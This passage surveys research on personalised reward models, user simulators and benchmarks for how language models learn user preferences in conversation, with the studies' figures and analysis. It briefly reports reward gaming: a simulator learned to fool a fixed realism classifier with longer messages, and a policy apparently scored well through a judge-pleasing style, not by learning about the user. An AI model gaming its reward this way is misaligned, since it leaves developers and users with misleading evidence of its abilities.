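A reward model that reads text can take a written description of the user as input. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses this approach and compares it with VPL. A written summary is more practical than a vector in that the user can read and correct it, and a new user needs only a new summary. However, a reward model trained on general preferences may give the summary little weight and keep rewarding what most people like.

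Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta used summaries of this kind in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) to learn from WildChat, a collection of more than one million ChatGPT conversations. They call the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a short *persona*, for example that the user likes answers with statistics and concrete evidence. In a sample of 5,000 users, 60 per cent seemed to want expert-level answers and 24 per cent answers for beginners, while half seemed to want long answers and 36 per cent short ones. Users differed much less on tone, with 85 per cent apparently wanting serious answers and 5 per cent casual ones.

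One version of RLHI makes the reward depend on the user's persona. Llama 3.1 8B writes 64 replies to a request, and a ready-made reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them with the persona as part of its input. The best and worst replies become a pair for DPO training. This works even if the user never reacted to the original answer.

The other version learns from messages in which users repeat a request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. By the researchers' count, these make up 27 per cent of all user messages and 83 per cent of those after the fifth turn of a conversation, while only about 1 per cent of all user messages express satisfaction. The model rewrites its earlier reply using the feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The researchers discard the pair if the persona-based reward rates the rewrite lower than the original.

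These complaints are informative, but they arrive after the reply they are about. Suppose a user asks when the football season starts, gets the American date and answers that they meant soccer. The rewrite gives the soccer date, and training makes that answer to the original question more likely. If the persona mentions an English club, the model learns a sensible inference, but if nothing in the persona or earlier dialogue points to soccer, it learns to guess, much as Andukuri and colleagues' model did when it trained on gold answers. A clarifying question would often be better in such cases, but the training data will include one only if the rewriting model happens to produce it.

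Jin and colleagues compared RLHI with training on rewrites made without the user's feedback, with a reward that ignored the persona, and with plain imitation of the preferred replies. Both versions of RLHI did better than strong baselines at personalisation and instruction following on held-out conversations, and a study with human judges gave similar results. The persona-based version also had a length-controlled win rate of 77.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. That benchmark measures general quality, so the result shows only that personal rewards did not reduce it.

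No collection of real mathematics conversations was available, so the researchers made synthetic ones. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions and had a simulated user point out which step looked wrong, without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The experiment used no personas, so it shows the value of conversational feedback more than that of personalisation.

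Even the data from real users is partly reconstructed. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies between them. A user who asked for statistics was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's replacement may have had a different fault or none. The researchers also kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, so RLHI depends on past conversations just as P-RLHF depends on past choices. The persona can grow while the model is in use, but it is unclear how much this helps new users because the study selected users with enough history.

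### Why knowing the user removes the reason to ask

A user-conditioned reward encourages a model to ask questions only if the model lacks reliable information about the user. In the teaching example, a question takes 0.1 off the score. If the policy receives an accurate vector or persona for the student before the lesson, it can choose the right lesson at once and score 1, whereas asking first would score 0.9. Asking is worthwhile if the description is right less than 90 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent, for example, relying on the description scores 0.85 on average.

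P-RLHF and RLHI put the description into the policy's input, and VPL does the same with z. This is sensible when the aim is a good reply to a known user, but the resulting policy is not trained to find out what a user wants, and for a new user its input contains only a generic vector or an empty persona. VPL and PReF do collect information about new users, but they use a separate procedure that picks the comparisons and ends before the conversation begins. PReF also chooses its questions based only on its uncertainty about the weights, so a question may be about friendliness when the user's next request is for a table of figures.

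Developers can teach a policy to ask users about themselves by training it on whole conversations in which the reward model receives a description of the user but the policy does not. CURIO's Exercise Recommendation task uses this setup.

### RLPA: a reward for the profile and a reward for using it

*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around this arrangement, called RLPA (Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Alignment). A simulated user has a hidden profile, and the policy starts with no information about it. At each turn, the policy writes a reply and its current guess at the profile, as a list of attributes and values. The policy receives the sum of two rewards.

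The *profile reward* compares the guess with the truth:

profile reward = 2 × (number of correct entries) / (entries in the guess + entries in the true profile).

If the true profile has five entries and the policy lists three, of which two are correct, the reward is 4/8, or 0.50. Adding a fourth entry raises the reward to 6/9, or about 0.67, if the entry is correct and lowers it to 4/9, or about 0.44, if it is wrong. On average, the policy gains by adding any entry with more than a 25 per cent chance of being right. The formula therefore rewards some guessing about people, which matters if the entry concerns something sensitive.

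For the *response reward*, a language model judges whether the reply fits the profile the policy has inferred. It also checks that the reply is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and the reward is zero if any of these qualities is missing. A reply that suits a wrong profile could pass this test, so the profile reward has to keep the inferred profile accurate.

Like CURIO's non-differential rewards, the profile reward depends on the level of accuracy at every turn, so it could favour longer conversations. If the length is fixed at ten turns, it favours learning early, because an attribute discovered at turn 2 adds to the reward at nine turns and one discovered at turn 10 only at one. The profile reward thus encourages the policy to ask questions, and the response reward encourages it to use the answers.

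Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as both the simulated user and the judge of replies. They tested it on ALOE, a benchmark of ten-turn conversations with users described in written profiles. One setting used new profiles with familiar kinds of attributes, and the other used new profiles with new kinds of attributes. The scores, out of 100, measure how well replies fit the user. The commercial models received a prompt to criticise and revise their own replies.

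| Model | Familiar attributes | New attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with DPO | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with RLPA | 73.4 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 54.7 |

RLPA made a 3-billion-parameter model about as good at this test as the much larger model that had trained it. GPT-4o has a higher average than the RLPA model in both settings, although the abstract claims that RLPA surpasses it. The RLPA model's replies improved more steadily during a conversation than GPT-4o's.

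RLPA's turn-by-turn results suggest that much of its score has little to do with learning about the user. With familiar attributes, it scored 62 on its first reply, after a single message from the user, and 80 by the tenth. In a separate 70-turn test, the accuracy of its profile was only 9 out of 100 after the first turn and took 50 turns to reach 53. With so little information about the user, the model can hardly fit its first reply closely to them. Training probably taught it a style that this kind of judge rates as personal for almost any user. The 18-point rise from the first reply to the tenth is a better measure of how much it gained from learning about the user.

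Zhao and colleagues also trained with each reward alone. The profile reward alone gave an average score of 45.5, and the tenth reply scored lower than the first. As in the *MaxIM* tests, an accurate description of the user was not enough. The response reward alone gave an average of 66.2, fairly close to the 73.4 for both together.

In another test, the researchers changed the user's profile at the sixth turn. RLPA's score dipped to 70 and recovered to 82 by the ninth turn, while the DPO model's score fell from 72 to 26 and recovered little. A stored vector or an old persona would also be out of date after such a change until someone updated it, so inferring preferences during the conversation has an advantage even with users the system already knows.

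None of these measures counts how often the model asked a question or whether its questions drew out useful information. The simulated user had instructions to reveal its profile gradually, so a model could build an accurate profile by paying attention and waiting. A real user asking about the football season may reveal nothing about themselves unless the model asks.

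## Do results with simulated users carry over to real ones?

Most of the personalisation results described so far come from policies trained with simulated users, and many of the tests used simulated users too. Developers rely on simulated users because recorded conversations don't show how a user would respond to a different reply. Suppose a log shows an assistant giving the date of the American football season and the user thanking it. If the policy instead asks which sport the user means, the log doesn't show how the user would have answered, or how they would have responded to anything the policy writes afterwards.

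People could supply the missing answers, but training needs a great many answers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, estimate that each of their training runs took on the order of 100,000 simulated conversations. In a separate human study, they paid participants ten dollars for a session of at least five turns. At that rate, one training run with people would cost about a million dollars.

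Simulated users remove one source of error and add another. A policy that trains on recorded conversations learns to continue dialogues that another model wrote, which causes the covariate shift that Gao and colleagues tried to avoid. A policy that trains with a simulator continues its own dialogues, but the answers in them may be unlike those of real users. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that a policy's average total reward with real users differs from its average with simulated users by at most

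R_max · Σ_i (H − i) · δ_i, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1.

H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest possible reward at one turn, and δ_i measures how far the simulator's answers at turn i depart from those of real users. Early errors matter most because they change the rest of the dialogue. If the simulator puts 5 per cent of its probability on the wrong answers at each turn, δ is 0.1. With R_max at 1, the limit is then 1.5 for five turns and 5.5 for ten. The limit grows this steeply because every turn's reward is added up. If the only reward is a single judgement at the end, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Both limits are worst cases, and neither gives the direction of the error.

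### How simulated users differ from people

The simulator is usually a chatbot prompted to play a user, and such chatbots tend to be too cooperative. Wang and colleagues found that they accept wrong answers or give away the right one too early, so a policy can earn reward without solving the task.

A personalisation test with cooperative simulated users overstates the benefit of asking questions. In the earlier teaching example, every student answered truthfully, so asking and adapting scored 0.90, against 0.70 for always offering activities. Suppose 40 per cent of real students ignore the question or tell the teacher to just decide, and the teacher then offers them activities. Asking scores 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.78, and its advantage shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. If the question also takes 0.2 off the score instead of 0.1, because real students mind it more, asking scores 0.68, which is below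 0.70, so the teacher should not ask.

Simulated users also state what they want earlier than real users do. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured what share of a user's requirements appeared in the first message. Real chatbot users gave 56 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted to act as users, gave 70 to 77 per cent. These were task requirements, but a simulator may reveal a personal preference in its prompt just as readily. A policy can then score highly on personalisation by following a stated preference, without inferring anything, and it gets less practice at drawing out what real users leave unsaid.

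The third difference is that prompted users are too alike. Suh and colleagues describe the behaviour of these users as nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. In the earlier example, the answer "I'm not sure" to a proposed activity raised the probability that a student liked stories from 0.30 to 0.63. If real students of both types give that answer equally often, the probability should stay at 0.30, but a policy that learned from the simulator would still act as if it were 0.63. Testing the policy on new personas would not reveal the mistake if the same language model played them. Testing it with a different simulator might, since the win rate of Andukuri and colleagues' model fell when other models played the user.

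Not every difference between simulated and real users favours the policy. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service chats in which 51 per cent of real users gave the merchant their contact details. When general-purpose models played the customers, the share ranged from 6 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 80 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Annotators found customers played by prompted models too cooperative in conversation, yet five of the six general-purpose models gave their details less often than real customers did.

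### A comparison with 283 participants

Suh and colleagues tested whether a more realistic simulator produces an assistant that people prefer. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with one of four simulators, and kept the rest of the training the same. All four simulators were versions of a 14-billion-parameter model.

- The fully prompted simulator wrote all the user's messages, following a role-play prompt and a goal.
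- The second simulator began with a real user's first message from WildChat, and the prompted model wrote the rest.
- The persona simulator added varied instructions to this, for example to be impatient, make typing errors or ask side questions.
- The human-trained simulator had learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 real WildChat conversations. It also began with a real first message.

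Each conversation had up to five exchanges. Two language models scored its helpfulness from 0 to 10, and GRPO trained the policy on their average score. The judges saw a summary of the user's goal, but the policy did not. A user-conditioned reward also needs information hidden from the policy, but here that information was what the user wanted done, not how they liked to be helped.

The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three language models that were not used in training check it against about 11 requirements.

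| Assistant | Requirements met | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | – |
| Fully prompted simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real first message, then prompted | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona simulator | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Human-trained simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

More realistic prompting helped, but the simulator that had learned from people helped more. Its advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from people. Increasing that simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements met from 60.7 to 64.8 per cent, but using a newer 32-billion-parameter model in the persona simulator brought no significant gain.

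For the human study, the researchers recruited 283 people on Prolific, an online platform. Each participant chose a topic from a list and worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They talked to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns. After each message, they saw both replies side by side, picked one and explained their choice, and the conversation continued from the reply they had picked. The study compared three of the assistants in pairs, with at least 90 participants for each pair.

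| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained simulator over starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Human-trained over fully prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Fully prompted simulator over starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the most common kind of simulator therefore made no measurable difference to real users, even though it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when that simulator played the user. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have reported a large improvement.

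Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators as a cheaper substitute for people. When the human-trained simulator played the user, the assistant from fully prompted training scored 72.9 and the one from human-trained simulation scored 82.5, which matches the order of the participants' preferences. But the assistant from fully prompted training also scored 12 points above the starting model's 60.9, and participants did not prefer it to the starting model. So a gain with an unfamiliar and fairly realistic simulator doesn't guarantee a gain with people. These scores were also the training reward, so part of the gain may reflect the two judges' preferences.

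The human study also provides little evidence about personalisation. Participants compared single replies, which is turn-level feedback. They could reject a question that would have helped two turns later, and if they preferred it, both assistants would benefit from the answer. One participant wrote that a reply from the better assistant "feels more personal and natural", but the researchers did not measure whether either assistant had learned that person's preferences. They also trained only one 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator, so the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs.

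### Single-turn training was hard to beat

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. They cut recorded conversations off after each user message, had the policy write the next reply, and rewarded only that reply, using the same judges and algorithm. This single-turn assistant met 61.0 per cent of the WildBench requirements, compared with 61.5 per cent for the multi-turn assistant trained with the human-trained simulator. In a direct comparison with that assistant, it won 49.3 per cent of the time, with a margin of 2.8 points. It beat the three assistants trained with prompted simulators in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons.

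Multi-turn training alone therefore did not improve on single-turn training, and with an unrealistic simulator it was worse. However, WildBench favours the single-turn assistant, because the test has the same form as that assistant's training and gives no credit for questions that help later in a conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-turn assistant with all five test simulators. The assistant trained with the persona simulator scored within about one point of the single-turn assistant with four of the simulators and 4.1 points lower with the fifth, which was a second human-trained simulator.

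The participants never saw the single-turn assistant, so the study provides no human evidence that multi-turn training is better than single-turn training. The 2024 experiments with simulated lessons don't provide any either, because they used no human raters.

### Training better simulated users

A simulator trained on human messages may write like a user but drift from its assigned goal. Gul and colleagues call a simulated conversation valid if it conveys at least 80 per cent of the user's requirements, ends properly, avoids crude errors such as copying the instructions, and passes at least one of three detectors of artificial text. By this standard, 80.2 per cent of real conversations are valid, compared with 14.1 per cent for the human-trained simulator from Suh and colleagues' study, the best result among earlier simulators, and 6.7 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol.

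Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2 per cent. They first trained it to imitate WildChat users, then used GRPO to reward it for conveying the requirements and for fooling a small classifier that separates real users from simulated ones. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps. When they kept it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns.

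The 46.2 per cent depends on a lenient test of naturalness, since a conversation passes if it fools just one detector. A detector trained on UserLM-2.0's conversations gave real conversations an average probability of about 96 per cent of being real, but gave the simulator's 9 per cent. That average was 25 per cent before the reinforcement learning stage, so although the training made the simulator more thorough, it also made it easier to recognise by this measure. When the simulator had seven requirements to convey, only 13 per cent of its conversations were valid. The main experiments compare the simulator with recorded human conversations and do not involve participants or train an assistant.

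Simulators trained by imitation can also differ from real users in the decisions they make. In *TRACER*, a simulator trained only to imitate real customers gave its contact details in 12 per cent of sessions, compared with 51 per cent for real customers. Chen and colleagues then trained it to follow the course of real sessions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had scored each real customer's interest at every turn, and the simulator had to produce such a score with each message. It earned reward for matching the real customer's final score and for following a similar path to it. The comparison of paths allows for differences in pace. If the real scores are 1, 2, 4 and the simulated ones are 1, 1, 2, 4, the only penalty is for the extra turn. After this training, 50.5 per cent of simulated customers gave their details, and 79 per cent of simulated sessions had the same outcome as the corresponding real session.

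Two of Chen and colleagues' tests involved people. In one, annotators saw a real conversation next to a simulated one and tried to identify the real customer. They were right 49.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were right 61.8 per cent of the time when the simulator was the imitation-only version, and over 98 per cent of the time when it was a general-purpose model. In the other test, people played the customer in 100 situations with seven assistants. The assistants were ranked by how often customers gave their details, and the ranking from these conversations agreed closely with the simulator's, with a rank correlation of 0.955. But seven assistants are few, and people playing a role have nothing at stake. Chen and colleagues leave training assistants with the simulator to future work.

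Wang and colleagues trained assistants with a simulator that had learned from people's real dialogues and had access to the correct answer. They rewarded the assistant according to how well its final answer matched the correct one. They report that training with simulated users beat training on recorded conversations, and that aligning the simulator with real dialogues improved results further. By contrast, Suh and colleagues found that prompted simulators did worse than recorded conversations on WildBench. The difference may be due to the reward, since matching a known answer depends less on a judge's tastes than a helpfulness score does. The gains Wang and colleagues report are on dialogue tasks.

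Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, focus on the user profile. They found that profiles a language model wrote in one pass were generic, so their method has a simulator act out a profile, compares the result with the real conversation, and revises the profile over several rounds. They applied it to 9,776 Chinese dialogues in fields including medicine, law and customer service. They also had experts score user messages sampled from the training dialogues, and used the scores to train a reward model for the simulator. The paper reports that the simulated users were more realistic and consistent than those from strong baselines. This method comes closer to what personalisation needs, although a profile fitted to one conversation may not predict how the same person behaves in the next.

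A simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private evaluation before each message, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the training evaluations from WildChat conversations. The researchers then compared the simulators' ratings with people's ratings in 909 existing conversations where an assistant had helped with mathematics or writing. The 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, compared with 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, and the difference was not significant.

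They then used the simulator's ratings to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which met 41.4 per cent of the WildBench requirements, up from 28.8 per cent before training. Training with a reward from a separate judge model gave 41.1 per cent and took more than twice the computation. But when the simulator both plays the user and supplies the reward, one that is too easily pleased distorts both the user's answers and the reward.

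The choice of simulator mattered less here than in Suh and colleagues' work. Under the separate judge, the assistant trained with a prompted simulator scored 39.8 per cent, and the one trained with a simulator that imitated human messages scored 40.6, a gap of less than one point. The gap was nearly five points in Suh and colleagues' closest comparison, which was between two simulators that both began with a real first message. The two studies used different models and judges, so the size of the benefit from human data is still uncertain. Naous and colleagues did not test their trained assistants with people.

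In longer conversations, the simulated user's answers may also become less realistic as training changes the policy and makes its replies less like those in the simulator's data. Suh and colleagues propose starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. They acknowledge that one or two simulated turns may be too few for the policy to learn the value of a clarifying question.

### Testing whether a model has learned to learn about people

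In a convincing test, participants would record their own preferences before the conversation and keep them hidden from the assistant. Afterwards, they would judge the whole conversation, including the time they spent answering questions. They would also compare the trained assistant with one given single-turn training on the same data, because an improvement over an untrained model could come from better writing.

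The test would also have to separate learning about a person from learning a style that most people like. Two participants could make the same request, and each could compare the final answer written for them with the one written for the other. If participants do not prefer their own answers, the assistant has not adapted in any way that matters to them. Andukuri and colleagues ran a related check by swapping profiles, but with simulated users. The test could also check, as the RLPA tests did, whether replies fit the participant better as the conversation goes on.

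Whole-conversation judgements require more participants. Suh and colleagues collected at least five judgements from each person. With one judgement from each of 90 people, the margin of error would be about 10 points, too wide to distinguish their 57 per cent preference from an even split. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a study would need roughly 400 participants per comparison.

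The participants should also include people with preferences that no simulated user had. If every simulated student liked either stories or activities, a policy could earn full reward by sorting students into those two groups, but it would fail with a student who wanted worked examples. A policy that had learned to elicit preferences more generally would ask this student more questions when neither option suited them. The closest test so far was in simulation, where RLPA scored much lower when the test profiles contained new kinds of attributes.

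## How well do current assistants pick up a user's preferences during a conversation?

Most of the training methods described so far exist only in small research models. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, tests assistants in everyday use. It uses 1,000 requests from the logs of a mainstream Chinese assistant, all from sessions in which the user had given negative feedback. A language model rewrote the requests to remove personal details.

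Each request comes with a profile of the user, which the researchers derived from logs and account data. It covers how often the user likes or dislikes replies, their age, the price of their phone, how much they use AI, their stage of life, their region and their schooling. One profile describes a well-educated working-age adult in a major city who uses AI a lot and tends to be critical. These profiles describe the user, but the assistant still has to guess how they like to be answered.

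Two evaluators score the assistants. The first is a reward model that compares two replies. It was trained on cases where a user had asked for a new version of a reply, on the assumption that the new version suited them better. The second is a simulated user that continues the conversation and rates it from 1 to 5 on four scales, including progress towards the goal. A conversation counts as resolved if progress reaches 5, and as abandoned if the simulated user leaves early with progress at 2 or below.

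| Assistant | Bradley–Terry score | Resolved | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +0.170 | 37.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.047 | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| Hunyuan-3 | +0.028 | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.010 | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.014 | 37.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.110 | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.132 | 30.7% | 1.9% |

The assistants differ little. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model would score the top assistant's reply higher than the bottom one's about 57 per cent of the time. The reward model, a version of Tencent's Hunyuan-3, may favour some styles over others.

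When the assistants received a user's profile, a reward model that also had the profile scored the personalised reply above the same assistant's ordinary reply only 45.2 per cent of the time. When the reward model did not have the profile, the figure was 37.5 per cent. Most assistants wrote shorter replies when given a profile, and those that shortened their replies most did worst. GPT-5.5 did not systematically shorten its replies, and it was the only assistant whose personalised replies beat its ordinary ones in all five groups of users (sorted by how they give feedback), even though it came sixth overall.

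Profiles had a win rate of 50.2 per cent when there was no earlier dialogue and 41.2 per cent when there was some. Hong and colleagues infer that the conversation already supplies much of what the profile would add. But even 50.2 per cent is no gain, so the test mostly shows that facts like age and phone price are a poor guide to what someone wants from a reply.

### Judges and users often disagree

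Hong and colleagues also checked automatic judges against real users. They collected 800 pairs of replies with the user's choice recorded in the logs, and had 18 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, pick the better reply. The models agreed with the users 55 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The specially trained reward model agreed 77 per cent of the time, and human annotators 83 per cent.

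The gap was widest for the 200 pairs that turned on the user's preferred style. There the general-purpose judges averaged 53.6 per cent, barely better than a coin toss, and the annotators 80.7 per cent. Giving the judges the user's profile raised their accuracy on these pairs by about ten points. The annotators had no profiles, so the dialogues probably contained clues to the user's taste that the judges missed. (People had also checked the pairs beforehand, which may have removed the cases that were hardest for a human to judge.)

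*AttuneBench* (2026) tested the emotional intelligence of eleven models in conversation. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly predicted 64.6 per cent of people's pairwise preferences. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced rankings that on average correlated slightly negatively with the human ones.

Judges seem more reliable when they only have to check a reply against a known preference. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's scores on such a task had a correlation of 0.88 with human scores. This supports giving the judge a description of the user, as a user-conditioned reward does. A developer who uses a general-purpose judge without such a description gets almost no usable signal about style. However, the pairs in *UXBench Pro* were single replies, and judges' agreement with users may be different for whole conversations.

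### A preference from many turns ago

The simplest test is whether an assistant still respects a preference the user expressed earlier. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a later question that a generic answer would probably violate the preference by answering. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of real conversations on other subjects between the preference and the question. Each preference comes in three forms: a direct statement, a choice between options, and a passing remark in a longer dialogue.

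The table shows how often three models respected a directly stated preference when recommending restaurants. The "reminder" is one extra sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

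Developers have since replaced all three models, so the scores are out of date, but the effect of the reminder is still informative. After 300 turns, o1-preview could find and apply the preference almost every time with the reminder but rarely did so without it, so its main problem was identifying when the preference was relevant.

### A preference that has changed

A user's preferences can also change over time. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, which has over 180 simulated user histories of up to 60 conversations each. A user might say they like pizza, later discover a gluten allergy, and then ask for food recommendations. The model must pick the most suitable of four replies, some of which fit the user's old situation. The best models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.5, chose correctly about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent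 for random guessing.

Models were better at describing changes in a user's preferences than at acting on them. Averaged over 15 models, accuracy was 72 per cent on questions about why a preference had changed, 62 per cent on questions about how it had developed, and only 43 per cent on making recommendations that fit the current preference.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. *UserToolBench* (2026) includes a small test with ten PersonaMem profiles, in which the model has to make exactly the right tool calls for the user's latest preference. GLM-5 succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 37.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 30.1 per cent. All three did much worse on tasks that needed several tools, so some failures may come from difficulty with tools rather than from misreading the user.

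*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and harder test. It simulates 360 users over six months, with an average of about 163,000 tokens of conversation per question. The user mentions a life event but does not say how it changed their preferences. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model chooses among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of them usually fits the old preference.

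Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, at 52.8 per cent. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all answered wrongly without the history. The reply that looks best to someone who hasn't seen the history is therefore usually wrong.

Models only modestly favour outdated preferences, although Li and colleagues emphasise this effect. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if errors were spread evenly. They scored only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Their main difficulty is therefore working out what the user likes at all. Stating preferences more explicitly raised average accuracy only from 27.0 to 27.9 per cent on the questions where the researchers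 tried it.

The clearest evidence about changes in a user's preferences comes from two of the newest models, tested on 200 questions. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 per cent. They scored no higher with only the relevant conversations, a median of about 5,300 tokens, so length was not the obstacle on these questions. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively. Retrieval, one of the best remedies in PrefEval, lowered scores here because the relevant conversation can look unrelated to the question, as when a conversation about a promotion bears on a question about being liked.

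But an assistant should not always infer that an event has changed a user's preferences, as *HorizonBench* rewards it for doing. To set up the simulation, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5 per cent of the events changed two to five of the six preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A promotion to chief executive may have more effect than most planned events, but an assistant that assumed new preferences after every event would often be wrong. It would be better to ask the user, but a multiple-choice test does not allow this.

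### A preference that the user has not mentioned

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models ask about preferences in travel planning. A simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals preferences indirectly, mostly when the model asks about them. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say that they have a packed schedule and want to spend little time in transit. The model can search for options and ask questions before recommending one option for each part of the trip, with a maximum score of 1.

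GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, while Claude 4 Sonnet drew out the largest share of preferences by asking, at 26 per cent. When the models could recommend several options and only the best counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, but the share of preferences it drew out by asking fell from 24 to 13 per cent. A model can therefore score well by covering many possibilities without learning much about the user, just as a generic lesson can earn a high shared reward.

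Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, separated finding out a preference from using it. They took questions with known answers, in subjects from mathematics to medicine, and gave simulated users hidden preferences about how to explain them. One user, Alice, has a medical question, knows little medicine and needs reassurance. Each model answered three times: without any information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the full list of preferences. The discovery score is

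100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic answer) / (fit with full list − fit of generic answer).

If the generic answer scores 3.0 for fit, the fully informed answer scores 4.0, and the answer given after asking questions scores 3.2, the discovery score is 20. A negative score means asking questions made the answer fit the user less well.

That happened in 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, or 29 per cent. The highest score was 40 and the lowest −50. The 21 models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were told to find out the user's preferences but asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more tended to do better overall, though forcing them to ask more did not help in mathematics and science. Personalisation also reduced the share of correct answers, from 65.2 per cent without it to 61.8 per cent with the full list and 60.1 per cent after asking.

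These models are also out of date, but newer ones still rarely ask questions unless told to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* introduces VagueBench, which removes information from real requests. For example, it reduces a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications to "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8 per cent of such requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6 per cent. The missing details concern the task more than personal taste, but assistants that rarely ask about the task are unlikely to ask about preferences such as how the user likes to learn.

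The researchers also compared two ways of making one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more.

| Version of the model | Asks when the request is vague | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the prompt, the model asked questions almost as often when it already had everything it needed as when it didn't. Only training taught it to tell the two cases apart. The simulated user was cooperative, so the gain would probably be smaller with real people.

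In the shopping conversations of *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model recovered more than 54 per cent of what the simulated shopper wanted. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. No model volunteered explanations of technical features, which a shopper may need before they can have a preference. For example, someone who has never compared laptop screens cannot say which kind they want, however well the assistant phrases the question.

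### What the scores reveal about training

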